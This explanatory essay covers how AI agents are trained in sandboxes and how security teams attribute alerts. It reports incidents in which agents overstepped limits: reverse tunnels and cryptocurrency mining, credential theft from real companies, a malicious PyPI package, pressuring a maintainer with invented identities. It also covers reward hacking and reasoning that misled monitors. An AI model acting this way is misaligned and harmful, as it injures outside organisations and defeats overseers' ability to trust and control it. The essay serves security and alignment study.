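# AI research and computer security: where one ends and the other begins in work on AI agents

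## How agents are trained and tested, and who protects the machines

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps. Companies train and test agents by letting them act on real computers, so two professions share the same machines. AI researchers shape and measure what the model does, while security staff protect the computers, networks and passwords the work depends on. When models only produced text, the two groups could mostly work without interfering with each other, but an agent's commands affect the machines they run on.

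Suppose an alarm goes off in a training cluster, the group of linked computers on which a company trains its models. One machine is contacting others in turn to see which of their services respond. On an ordinary office network, a security analyst would suspect an intruder with a stolen password. In a training cluster, the cause may also be a misconfigured program, or an agent that has run into trouble with its task and is searching the network for help. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that agents scanned for reachable servers that might hold useful code. Their paper, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describes the system on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. The analyst investigating the alarm has to decide whether to disconnect the machine before anyone knows the cause, and doing so may end an expensive experiment.

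### One task from start to score

In one common kind of task, an agent has to fix a bug in a program. Each attempt is part of a run, which is a single job of training or testing a model and usually includes a great many attempts.

At DeepSeek, the training software begins by requesting a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent's actions. The request specifies how much memory the sandbox gets, how long it may sit idle and which parts of the network it may reach. The platform then assembles the sandbox from a basic operating system, the faulty program and any tools the task requires. The model runs elsewhere, on trusted servers with specialised chips. A single gateway connects those servers to the sandboxes, where the model's untrusted code is executed. The sandbox runs each command the model writes and returns the output, and the model then writes the next command. Files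 the agent has changed and programs it has started stay in place between commands. The median sandbox lasts about a quarter of an hour, but one in a hundred lasts more than three hours.

When the agent stops, a grader scores the result. The grader is often another program. To grade a bug fix, for example, it would run tests on the repaired code and count how many pass. The training system for coding agents described in *LEGO-RL* (2026) works similarly. It gives every attempt a fresh sandbox and scores the attempt by automatically checking the sandbox's final state.

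Training then uses the score to update the model through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring attempts more likely in future. The update takes into account only the score, not the reasons for it. An evaluation, which tests what a model can or tends to do, follows nearly the same steps but does not update the model. The agent's commands still affect the machines exactly as they would in training. Huang and colleagues run both training and evaluations on the same platform.

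The number of sandboxes can make an alarm hard to trace. A single job at DeepSeek may request 32,000 sandboxes, and one unit of the platform, with about 160 machines, serves some 3 million sandboxes a day and has had more than 380,000 open at once. Other developers work at a similar scale; *Sandman* (2026), which describes another sandbox service for training agents, reports millions of sandboxes on a shared cluster. No team could watch this many attempts one by one, so researchers mostly work from totals, such as the share of tasks solved, and open individual records when a total looks odd. Linking a burst of strange traffic to one attempt, and then to the person who launched the run, can require a separate investigation.

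### Why sandboxes have openings

In *What went wrong*, a CNN report of July 2026, Gold describes a sandbox as a confined environment that keeps its contents separate from the rest of the world. In practice the separation is deliberately partial. Most software depends on packages, which are ready-made code that other people publish in public registries. An agent that cannot install packages often cannot start the program it has to repair. Other tasks need a data file or a web page from outside.

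A company can load some of this material in advance, and DeepSeek does. But its container sandboxes drew on more than 100,000 different task workspaces in a single week, and nobody can foresee every package that an agent will reasonably need. So developers leave some access open and try to limit it. DeepSeek sets the limits for each task. For instance, a sandbox may have access to the main registry of Python packages but not to its JavaScript counterpart. *Avalon-M1* (2026), on the training of another model, also describes a separate sandbox for each session with restricted network access. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its own arrangement in a technical report on the July 2026 intrusion, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted each agent to have a usable computer, with a command line, a browser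 and the means to install packages, and controlled the network separately. Some runs were to have no internet access or tools, while others needed limited browsing or packages.

Companies avoid connecting every sandbox directly to the internet by putting a service in between. A package mirror is an internal server that fetches packages from the public registries and passes copies to the sandboxes. A web cache does something similar for web pages. OpenAI used both, and chose internal mirrors for reliability as well as safety. Because the mirror must communicate with both the sandboxes and the internet, a flaw in it can join two networks that the designers meant to keep apart.

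Thousands of attempts also share the same mirror, since a separate copy for every sandbox would be wasteful. Such shared services can link sandboxes that are otherwise separate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes an example in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Tens of thousands of OpenAI agents ran in separate sandboxes but installed software from one package repository. The repository did not keep its users' activity apart, so an agent could notice what other agents had been installing. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same login for it by design.

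Researchers have their own reason to care about these services. If a package mirror fails, agents fail their tasks for reasons unrelated to the model, and Huang and colleagues warn that such outages corrupt training rewards and evaluation results. Because the mirror is part of both the security barrier and the experiment, an analyst who takes it offline may protect the network but will probably spoil the scores of every run that depends on it.

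Sandboxes also differ in strength. A container shares its host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel and isolates better, but it starts more slowly and uses more memory. DeepSeek uses containers for most software tasks and small virtual machines for security-sensitive ones, and it places the containers inside larger virtual machines as a further barrier. Some of this protection is against accidents. One DeepSeek agent ran an ordinary text search over the entire file system and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, which could look like sabotage to an outside observer.

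### Tests with the safeguards off

Some evaluations measure abilities that could do serious harm. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. A model that refused to try would score zero however skilled it was, and the developer would learn only that the refusal works. OpenAI therefore runs the test without its production classifiers, which block high-risk hacking requests in its products. It wants to find the upper limit of the model's ability before release and design safeguards to match. For the same reason, OpenAI lets some agents in these tests reason at far greater length than its products allow.

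OpenAI's production environment consists of the systems that serve customers, and its research environment consists of the internal systems for training and testing models. In production, its coding agent has standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model can review risky actions before they take effect. Research runs often have neither protection. After the intrusion, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on one test, ExploitGym. It reported that agents running with its production instructions and software attacked out-of-scope systems at less than one per cent of the rate seen under the plainer research set-up.

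Monitoring was also uneven. Reasoning monitoring is the automated reading of a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not apply it to every run in which a model had tools, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This arrangement made some sense while the public was the main source of risk, because the public has no access to the research environment. But when a developer removes a model's safeguards to measure its hacking skill, containment depends almost entirely on the sandbox and the network rules.

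### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. It is possible because a grader measures only a stand-in for what the researchers want. Suppose an agent is asked to add a missing function to a software package and has permission to install packages. It can install a newer release that already includes the function and copy the code, which passes the tests with a perfect score even though the agent did not write the function. Huang and colleagues observed agents searching through newer releases in this way.

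The agent in this example broke no access rule, since it used an opening that the task required. Other DeepSeek agents searched the sandbox platform's own logs for leftover answers, which starts to look like a security problem as well as a scoring problem. Even when security is not involved, researchers find it hard to tell acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones, because good engineers also look for existing code and save effort. OpenAI concedes that it sometimes wants agents to take shortcuts.

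A strange score is not always caused by the agent. *LEGO-RL* records shortcuts that exposed grading information, but also faults in the environment that made the reward independent of anything the agent did. When scores jump suddenly, researchers have to work out whether the model improved, found a way around the task, or something broke, much as a security analyst has to work out what set off an alarm.

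### Two jobs on the same machines

Researchers are usually responsible for the tasks, the rewards and the model's behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has advertised a research post that involves designing training environments and evaluations, as well as building the infrastructure for reinforcement learning. Researchers use the machines, but they also write much of the software that controls how agents reach them.

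Security staff are responsible for the networks, the credentials (passwords and other digital keys) and the alerts. They also lead incident response, the work of detecting, stopping, investigating and repairing a breach or failure. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* describes a security team whose job is to protect the company's technology, people and products, and lists "enabling researchers" among the team's principles.

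For years such teams worried mainly about theft. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) names unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as the most important thing to protect. Research machines could contact only outside addresses on an approved list. Access to stored weights needed the consent of several people and expired after a set time. OpenAI allowed exceptions, with other controls to compensate, because experiments change quickly and researchers need enough access to be productive. It did not list the model in training among the possible attackers.

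Security restrictions have drawbacks, and most of them fall on researchers. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 personal essay by a staff member of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how strict security would affect daily work. Researchers would have to wait for approval before running an experiment or using a new tool, face limits on what data may leave the system, and have fewer colleagues with whom to discuss results. The author argues that safety research might suffer more than other research because so much of it consists of probing the newest models. The author still thinks strict security is worth these drawbacks, but offers no measurements of them.

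For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts on how to protect AI companies' technical secrets. The experts did not generally deny that strong security was needed or that it was burdensome, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the burden in a given company. The study asked them about theft, not agents that act on their own, but the same trade-off applies to a sandbox. Even Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed standard for defence against the world's most capable state hackers, want security rules that are "productivity-optimised". When OpenAI tightened its research environment in the summer of 2026, it reported great expense and delays to its research.

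An agent's conduct concerns both the researchers, who are responsible for what the model does, and the security team, which is responsible for the resulting network traffic. If that traffic sets off an alarm at night, the alarm goes to the security team because it comes from a network tool. The analyst can see which machine sent the traffic but may not know what task the agent had, what the grader rewarded, or whether the test included scanning a network. The researcher who launched the run knows all of this but may not be on call.

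## Safety and security as two kinds of problem

In engineering, safety means protection against harm that a system causes through its own behaviour or failure, while security means protection against harm from someone who works against the system. A bridge has a safety problem if it may collapse in a storm and a security problem if saboteurs could easily blow it up. AI researchers who study a model's conduct mostly think in terms of safety, while the staff who guard the computers think in terms of security.

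In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A secure system keeps confidential data private, keeps its data unaltered and stays available to its users even under attack. In their account, a security problem consists of an asset worth protecting, an adversary and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. A self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but open to remote hacking, and a medical system can guard its records well but give biased diagnoses.

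Lin and colleagues use an example from communications to show why the two problems need different tools. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether noise has garbled the text. The checksum is useless against Eve, who deliberately changes the message, because she can compute a new checksum for the altered version. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

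### Where the criteria disagree

People who separate safety from security use some mix of four criteria: whether there is an adversary, whether anyone intends harm, what the defender wants to protect, and whether the threat adapts to the defence. An eavesdropper is a security problem by all four criteria and line noise is a safety problem by nearly all of them, but other cases are harder to classify.

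Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security mainly by intent. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, draws a similar line: safety covers cases where none of the parties is malicious, and security covers cases where at least one is. He calls this usage conventional but not universal, and notes that the line can blur. For example, when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the user may reword it, perhaps adding that they will lose their job without an answer. The rewording works much like an attack on the chatbot's restrictions, even though the user isn't malicious.

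Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, start instead from what the defender wants to protect. They define safety work as addressing the bad consequences of AI failures, and security work as protecting particular components, properties or functions of a system. They suggest that this difference helps explain a dispute over jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its trained refusals. If a jailbroken model reveals only information found in any library, the consequences hardly matter, but an engineer whose job is to protect the refusal mechanism would still count it as a failure.

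Adaptation matters largely because it affects how long a repair lasts. A corrected rounding error stays corrected, but a burglar who finds a new lock on the door may try the window. Adaptation does not require malice. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without intending to, and doctors still have to plan for the next resistant strain.

Official usage is inconsistent about whether malicious use of AI is a safety problem or a security problem. According to Lin and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 counted it as a safety risk and used "security" only for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. In February 2025 the British government, which had supported that report, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, explaining that the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons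 development, cyberattacks and fraud. That June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which uses neither word.

Lin and colleagues trace the broad use of "safety" to the field's early worries about AI far more capable than people. The word then meant protecting humanity from such systems in general. That history does little to help a company decide which team should handle an agent's misconduct, and OpenAI has said that agent behaviour does not fit its existing incident categories.

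### Four invented cases

Suppose a company keeps its evaluation results in a database, and one morning the database is empty. Here are four invented explanations.

- **An outside hacker** stole a password, copied the results and wiped the database to hide the theft.
- **A dishonest employee** had falsified some of the results and deleted them all, using a valid login, before an audit.
- **A crashed script** restarted with a blank where a folder name should have been, and deleted everything it could reach.
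- **An agent** had the task of getting a program to run on a machine whose disk was full. Its own login did not permit it to delete the database. It found an administrator's password in an old log file, used it to delete the database, and then completed the task.

The company lost the same asset in each case, so what it wanted to protect does not distinguish them. The other three criteria do, but they lead to different conclusions about the agent.

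| Case | Is there an adversary? | Did anyone intend harm? | Does the threat adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dishonest employee | Yes, with valid access | Yes | Yes |
| Crashed script | No | No | No |
| Agent | Nobody set out to attack the company | The deletion was deliberate, but harm was not the goal | Yes |

Lin and colleagues list malicious insiders among the adversaries, so the employee is a security problem even though the login was genuine. The script is only a safety problem. The company can correct it and add a check for blank folder names, and the script will not adapt to evade the check.

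Judged by intent, the agent also belongs under safety. Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives among the causes of safety failures, and Rescorla classifies as safety a similar real incident in which an AI agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment. But "unintended harm" is ambiguous here, because the agent may have planned the deletion in writing several steps ahead even though its developers did not intend it.

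Now suppose the company removes the password from the log file and runs the task again. The disk is still full and the agent still has to get the program running, so it may search for another password or use a program with wider permissions to do the deleting. The agent adapts to each barrier, as a hacker would, so a repair that would have stopped the script for good may only delay the agent.

The agent may nevertheless have no goal beyond its task. If someone gives it a larger disk, it no longer has a use for the administrator's password, while the hacker would still want the data. The company can also change the agent's instructions or the way it scores the task, but it has no such influence over a hacker. The threat of prosecution might deter the employee but would probably not deter the agent. Fixes such as a larger disk or new instructions depend on the agent's goal being as narrow as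 it looks, and one deleted database is not enough to establish that. The model might have learned a broader habit of ignoring access rules, which would reappear on other tasks.

Rescorla's practical advice avoids this uncertainty. When deciding what an agent may reach, he recommends treating the model as "maximally malicious", so that its tools and permissions are the main limit on the damage it can do. The same precaution protects against a dishonest model provider, a badly worded instruction, and an attacker who hides commands in text the agent reads, although restricting an agent's permissions also makes it less useful. Rescorla classifies spontaneous misbehaviour as a safety issue, but he wants developers to contain it with security methods. That seems right for the invented agent too, because its motive matters much less to the engineer deciding who can delete a database than to the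 researcher who has to retrain the model.

### Analysing both together

Some systems engineers prefer not to start from the distinction. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) argues that people can define terms however they like, so definitions should be judged by whether they help solve the problem. She proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security, along with joint methods of analysis based on systems theory, which looks at how the parts of a system interact as well as whether each part works.

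In an analysis of this kind, engineers first list the losses they cannot accept. They then work out which actions, by people or by software, could lead to those losses, and which controls are supposed to prevent them. They ask only near the end whether somebody might cause the loss deliberately. For the database, the unacceptable loss is the destruction of every copy of the results. One sensible control is a rule that no single login can delete both the database and its backup. This helps against the hacker, the employee, the script and the agent, so the company can adopt it without first deciding which is the greatest threat.

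Industries with a long record of safety engineering have reached a related position, which Netkachova and Bloomfield's *Security informed safety* states as "if it's not secure, it's not safe". For example, a power plant's safety calculations may assume that the control room controls the valves, and an intruder who can command the valves invalidates those calculations. Lin and colleagues add that security also depends on safety. A model that follows instructions in its inputs too readily has a safety flaw, which an attacker can exploit by planting instructions in a web page or an email.

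Engineers using a joint analysis still have to account for adaptation when they decide how strong each control should be. A backup on the same network would survive the crashed script if the script had no path to it, but an agent that has an administrator's password and still needs disk space might delete it.

### The dispute over the security mindset

For years before AI agents broke into any computer systems, people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers or users want, argued about whether they should think like security experts. This idea comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier's essay *The Security Mindset* (2008). Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box contained a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to post them to. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post,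 but Schneier was more interested in the fact that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he put on the card.

Schneier, who was not discussing AI, argued that engineers usually think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. Security professionals do not have to exploit the weaknesses they notice, but people who never look at a system this way will miss most of its security problems. He thought the habit was valuable well outside computing and suspected that it was harder to teach than technical knowledge.

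Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI alignment. He starts from the premise that a deliberate search can find failures that chance would never reach. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has roughly one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of causing trouble. Even at a billion random inputs a second, the program would run without fault until the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may still find one of the bad inputs, because they don't search at random.

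Yudkowsky then argues that the essential part of an attack is optimisation, not the attacker's hostility. Optimisation here means any process that systematically selects for certain outcomes and so pushes a system into states its designers never imagined. If he is right, a sufficiently capable AI system could put the same strain on its own safeguards as an attacker would, simply by searching hard for ways to reach a goal.

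The third step concerns defence. A programmer with what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the password file, so encrypts the file and hides the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and a thief might trick it into doing so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a login but cannot turn back into the password. This removes the assumption that nobody will read the file, and Yudkowsky wants AI developers to remove assumptions in the same way. For instance, they should not have to guess how fast an AI might improve itself if they can build it to stop after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a person to check it. He also prefers a list of approved methods to a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can foresee everything that should be forbidden.

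He also concludes from this that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, even if they expect it to fail. Hacking evaluations with the safeguards off come uncomfortably close to breaking this rule. The developer wants the model to find working attacks on the test's targets but has to hope that it won't find one on the sandbox.

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) doubts that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to alignment research. He argues that most fields are unlike security and that machine learning has peculiarities of its own. Swapping two steps in a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense and may create a serious vulnerability, whereas neural networks often tolerate rough changes that would wreck a cryptographic system or a rocket. Pope concludes that people should be wary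 of importing intuitions into machine learning from any other field.

Pope's more direct objection is that training usually has no adversary. If a security product blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers will study it, and before long it will block almost none. If an alignment technique gives a model good values 99 per cent of the time, Pope considers it very close to a full solution, because the training procedure does not adapt to defeat it. Deployed models do face hostile users who look for prompts that make them misbehave, but he says the hostility comes from the users, not from a model such as ChatGPT. He adds that no human is immune to every pressure either, and that what matters is whether a person or a model seeks out or avoids situations that would corrupt them.

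Pope also questions whether alignment researchers can learn by breaking things, as security experts do. Security researchers can usually show that an attack works, and their field has established but imperfect ways to judge what the attack means for the whole system. When an alignment method appears to fail, researchers tend to disagree about whether anything important has broken.

One reply, the essay *Where does adversarial pressure come from*, argues that a situation can be adversarial even if there is no enemy. Every safety plan rests on assumptions, for instance that the training data contain nothing harmful. If all of them are true, including the assumption that they are sufficient, the system is safe. But if one is false, a system built to work out what is true becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. For example, developers might delete a harmful subject from the training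 data but leave a gap so distinctive that a capable enough model could infer what was missing. The essay treats a situation as adversarial if the developer would now prefer the AI to be less capable.

This reply moves too quickly from what a system knows to what it does. In the discussion of a related essay, *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, one reader objects that an intelligent system could notice that an assumption was going to fail and do nothing about it. The system also needs an incentive to exploit the false assumption. In reinforcement learning, a reward for finishing the task can provide that incentive, even if nobody wishes the developer harm.

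Pope concedes that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he denies that this possibility makes the work of training good values adversarial today. He wants research to aim at methods that do not produce hostile systems. Yudkowsky wants that too but, as Pope acknowledges, thinks it is much harder. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how often ordinary training will go wrong, a question that analogies to passwords and rockets cannot answer.

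### What agents that find real flaws add

When Pope wrote in 2023, the familiar example of hostile search was a person typing prompts into a chatbot. Models can now do the searching themselves. Rescorla cites Mozilla's report that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Anthropic's own report that the model found zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them, in every major browser. Browsers are large programs whose makers already employ security specialists to look for such flaws.

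The results strongly support Yudkowsky's first premise, that deliberate search finds failures which ordinary use does not reveal. They also make Pope's remark that users supply the hostility less reassuring, because an agent can now supply the skill for an attack even if the person who launched it asked for something harmless. They are not evidence that the models have hostile values, since a model that looks for browser flaws on request is doing its job. The results are therefore consistent with Pope's claim that training need not produce an enemy.

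Pope's 99 per cent argument is about the chance that a training method produces a model with good values, and for that purpose one success may be enough. A barrier around an agent, however, is tested again with each attempt to get past it. If an agent probed the barrier once in each of the 3 million sandboxes that one unit of DeepSeek's platform serves daily, and the barrier held 99 per cent of the time, it would fail 30,000 times a day. Most agents have no reason to probe, so the real number would be far lower, but it could rise if agents were rewarded for reaching something on the other side. The barrier's designers are then in a position closer to that of Pope's security company than that of his alignment researcher.

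Neural networks may well be as strange as Pope says, but the sandboxes, package mirrors and login systems around them are ordinary software with ordinary bugs. Security experience applies directly to that software, whoever is right about training, though it may still not be enough. In Yudkowsky's follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a competent engineer can protect a simple internet service by looking up standard practice and using well-tested software, but the builders of a very new kind of system have to invent the practice. AI companies are somewhere in between. Firewalls and passwords are old technology, but few organisations have had to run thousands of AI agents on their own network that are skilled at finding flaws and have the tools they need to work.

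Agents that attack real computers also provide some of the clear signals that Pope found missing from alignment research, because investigators can often determine from logs whether an agent reached a machine that was off limits. If it did, the company knows that its containment failed, but not whether the model's values are at fault. This is why people who agree that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 still disagree about the cause.

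## Telling a model's behaviour from an intruder's

Attribution means finding out whether an attacker, a misconfiguration or the model caused an alert, and what the company should do next depends on the answer. If an attacker has stolen a password, the company has to find out what else the attacker can reach. If a setting is wrong, an engineer can correct it. If the model caused the alert, other runs of the same model may be behaving the same way, and training may be reinforcing the behaviour.

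Organisations that work with agents also face ordinary intruders. METR (2026) reported two cases. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for publicly available AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May METR saw attackers systematically probing its public-facing systems, including a failed attempt to get internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR distinguished these incidents from hacking by agents during its own evaluations, and an initial scan had found no evidence of such hacking.

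The possible causes can also combine. A wrong setting may open a path that an agent then takes, or an attacker may plant instructions on a web page for an agent to read. Proof that the agent sent the traffic therefore doesn't rule out a wrong setting or an attacker.

### The ROME case

*Let It Flow* (Weixun Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba suspected a security fault, then found that its own model was the cause. The team was training ROME, an open-source agent model for programming and other multi-step work. The training platform already had rules for what each sandbox could contact outside it.

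Early one morning the team met urgently because Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall had flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. The researchers had seen no sign of a problem in their training curves. Some alerts were for attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large amounts of calculation.

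The team first treated this as a conventional security incident, perhaps caused by wrong settings for outbound traffic or a break-in from outside. That was a sensible guess, because criminals who take over cloud machines often use them to mine cryptocurrency at someone else's expense, and a training cluster has many suitable chips.

But the violations kept returning across several runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its system records and reinforcement learning traces. The strange traffic consistently coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model logs for those attempts, the researchers saw the agent itself starting the tool calls and programs that led to the traffic.

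In the most striking instance, the agent opened a reverse tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel starts from the inside, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it, and it can give someone outside a way in. The agent also diverted some of the training chips to cryptocurrency mining. The task prompts did not ask for the tunnel or the mining, and the tasks required neither.

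The team responded by changing the model's training. It pooled the logs from the whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups: harmful actions, failures to keep to set boundaries, and behaviour that people could not interpret or audit. It then built practice tasks with hidden traps. In one type, an agent editing code could finish sooner by altering a protected system file. In others, the trap was a malicious instruction in the prompt, the code or a tool's description. The team paired these tasks with example attempts that avoided the trap and used them in later training. In its account of the incident, the team did not report changing the firewall or the sandbox rules, or measuring whether the mining and tunnelling stopped.

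There is good evidence that the agent's commands produced the traffic, because the firewall and the training system kept separate records that repeatedly matched. The evidence about why the agent did it is much weaker. Wang and colleagues call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning, which suggests that it served some further goal. But mining does not obviously help repair a program, and they quote no reasoning in which the agent wanted money or computing power for its task. They also do not compare earlier and later versions of the model or report whether attempts that included mining scored higher, either of which would help show whether training had encouraged the behaviour.

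The account also doesn't identify who controlled the outside address or who would have received the money, which matters for attribution. If somebody had hidden instructions in code that the agent downloaded, the agent would have been doing an attacker's work, but the logs would still show the agent issuing the commands. Nothing in the account points to such an attacker, but the fact that the prompt doesn't mention mining doesn't rule one out.

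### From an alert to a command

The ROME team solved its problem by combining records that different people keep in most organisations. An investigation usually starts with network records, which show the source, destination and time of the traffic and come from security staff or a cloud provider. These records seldom identify the agent, because many sandboxes can share one machine and one address.

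The investigator therefore needs identifiers that link the connection to a sandbox, the sandbox to an attempt at a task, and the attempt to a run and the person who launched it. The engineers who operate the training platform are most likely to have them. Sandboxes often last only minutes, so the records containing these identifiers have to outlast the sandbox, and the clocks on the different systems have to agree.

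The investigator next checks the record of the agent's commands, its tool calls and the output it received. Researchers normally keep this record because they need it for training and scoring. A command to contact the flagged address, issued just before the alert, is about the strongest link an investigator can hope for. Timing alone is much weaker evidence on a large cluster. With thousands of sandboxes open, some agent is running code at almost every moment, so an intruder's traffic would also coincide with agent activity. The traffic has to match particular attempts, and it should be absent from others. Wang and colleagues report such a match but give no figures for it.

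Other records can show that the model was not responsible. Security staff hold login records, which may show a password in use from an unfamiliar place. Traffic that continues after every agent has stopped also suggests an intruder or a faulty program. If an idle sandbox with the same settings can also reach the internet, the settings are at least part of the explanation. The task's designer may be the only person who knows whether that access was intended, and may work for another company. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to check whether they could reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts and approvals, and anything it left behind.

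Researchers usually have the agent's written reasoning too. Unlike firewall logs, it can show what the agent was trying to do and what kind of environment it thought it was in. It is also the evidence most likely to mislead, as Anthropic found when it investigated its own models.

### Anthropic's search for victims

The ROME team had to find out who or what had caused an alert, whereas Anthropic already had complete records of its models' actions and had to check whether they had broken into anyone's systems. Anthropic began searching old transcripts of its hacking tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. In six of these runs, which Anthropic grouped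 into three incidents, the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside testing company, supplied the environments. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and neither company knew.

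- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in all four that the system was real, and did not stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose leaked credentials Claude then used to go further into that company's systems.
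- **An internal research model** scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

PyPI's automated security had removed the package, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything. Anthropic had not noticed either, although the first of these runs took place in April. Once the company read the transcripts, it took about a day to attribute the activity. It stopped all its hacking tests on the day the review began, and told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July.

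Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

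The September report also withdraws part of the July explanation. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The main evidence was that Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that basis.

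Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool output that the model had received during the PyPI incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but during the task it explained them away or ignored the question of whether the system was real. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning, though some of the model's answers to later questions contradicted each other.

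The same reasoning could mislead an automated investigator. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read transcripts after the event and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real system was involved. A log of where the package went does not depend on the model's reasoning. An investigator can therefore use an agent's reasoning to form a theory about why it acted, but should use other records to establish what it did and to whom.

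### An alert that reached the right people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had both kinds of evidence within minutes. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. On a government research network, this could easily have been the work of a spy or a thief. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AISI stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert.

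AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, which covered seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press a project's maintainer to accept its code. It also sent harmful files and messages to real people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

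Someone outside had also noticed. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malware. The agent then used a second account to discredit him. Demir could see what the code did and which account had posted it, but AISI held the records linking that account to a British government test.

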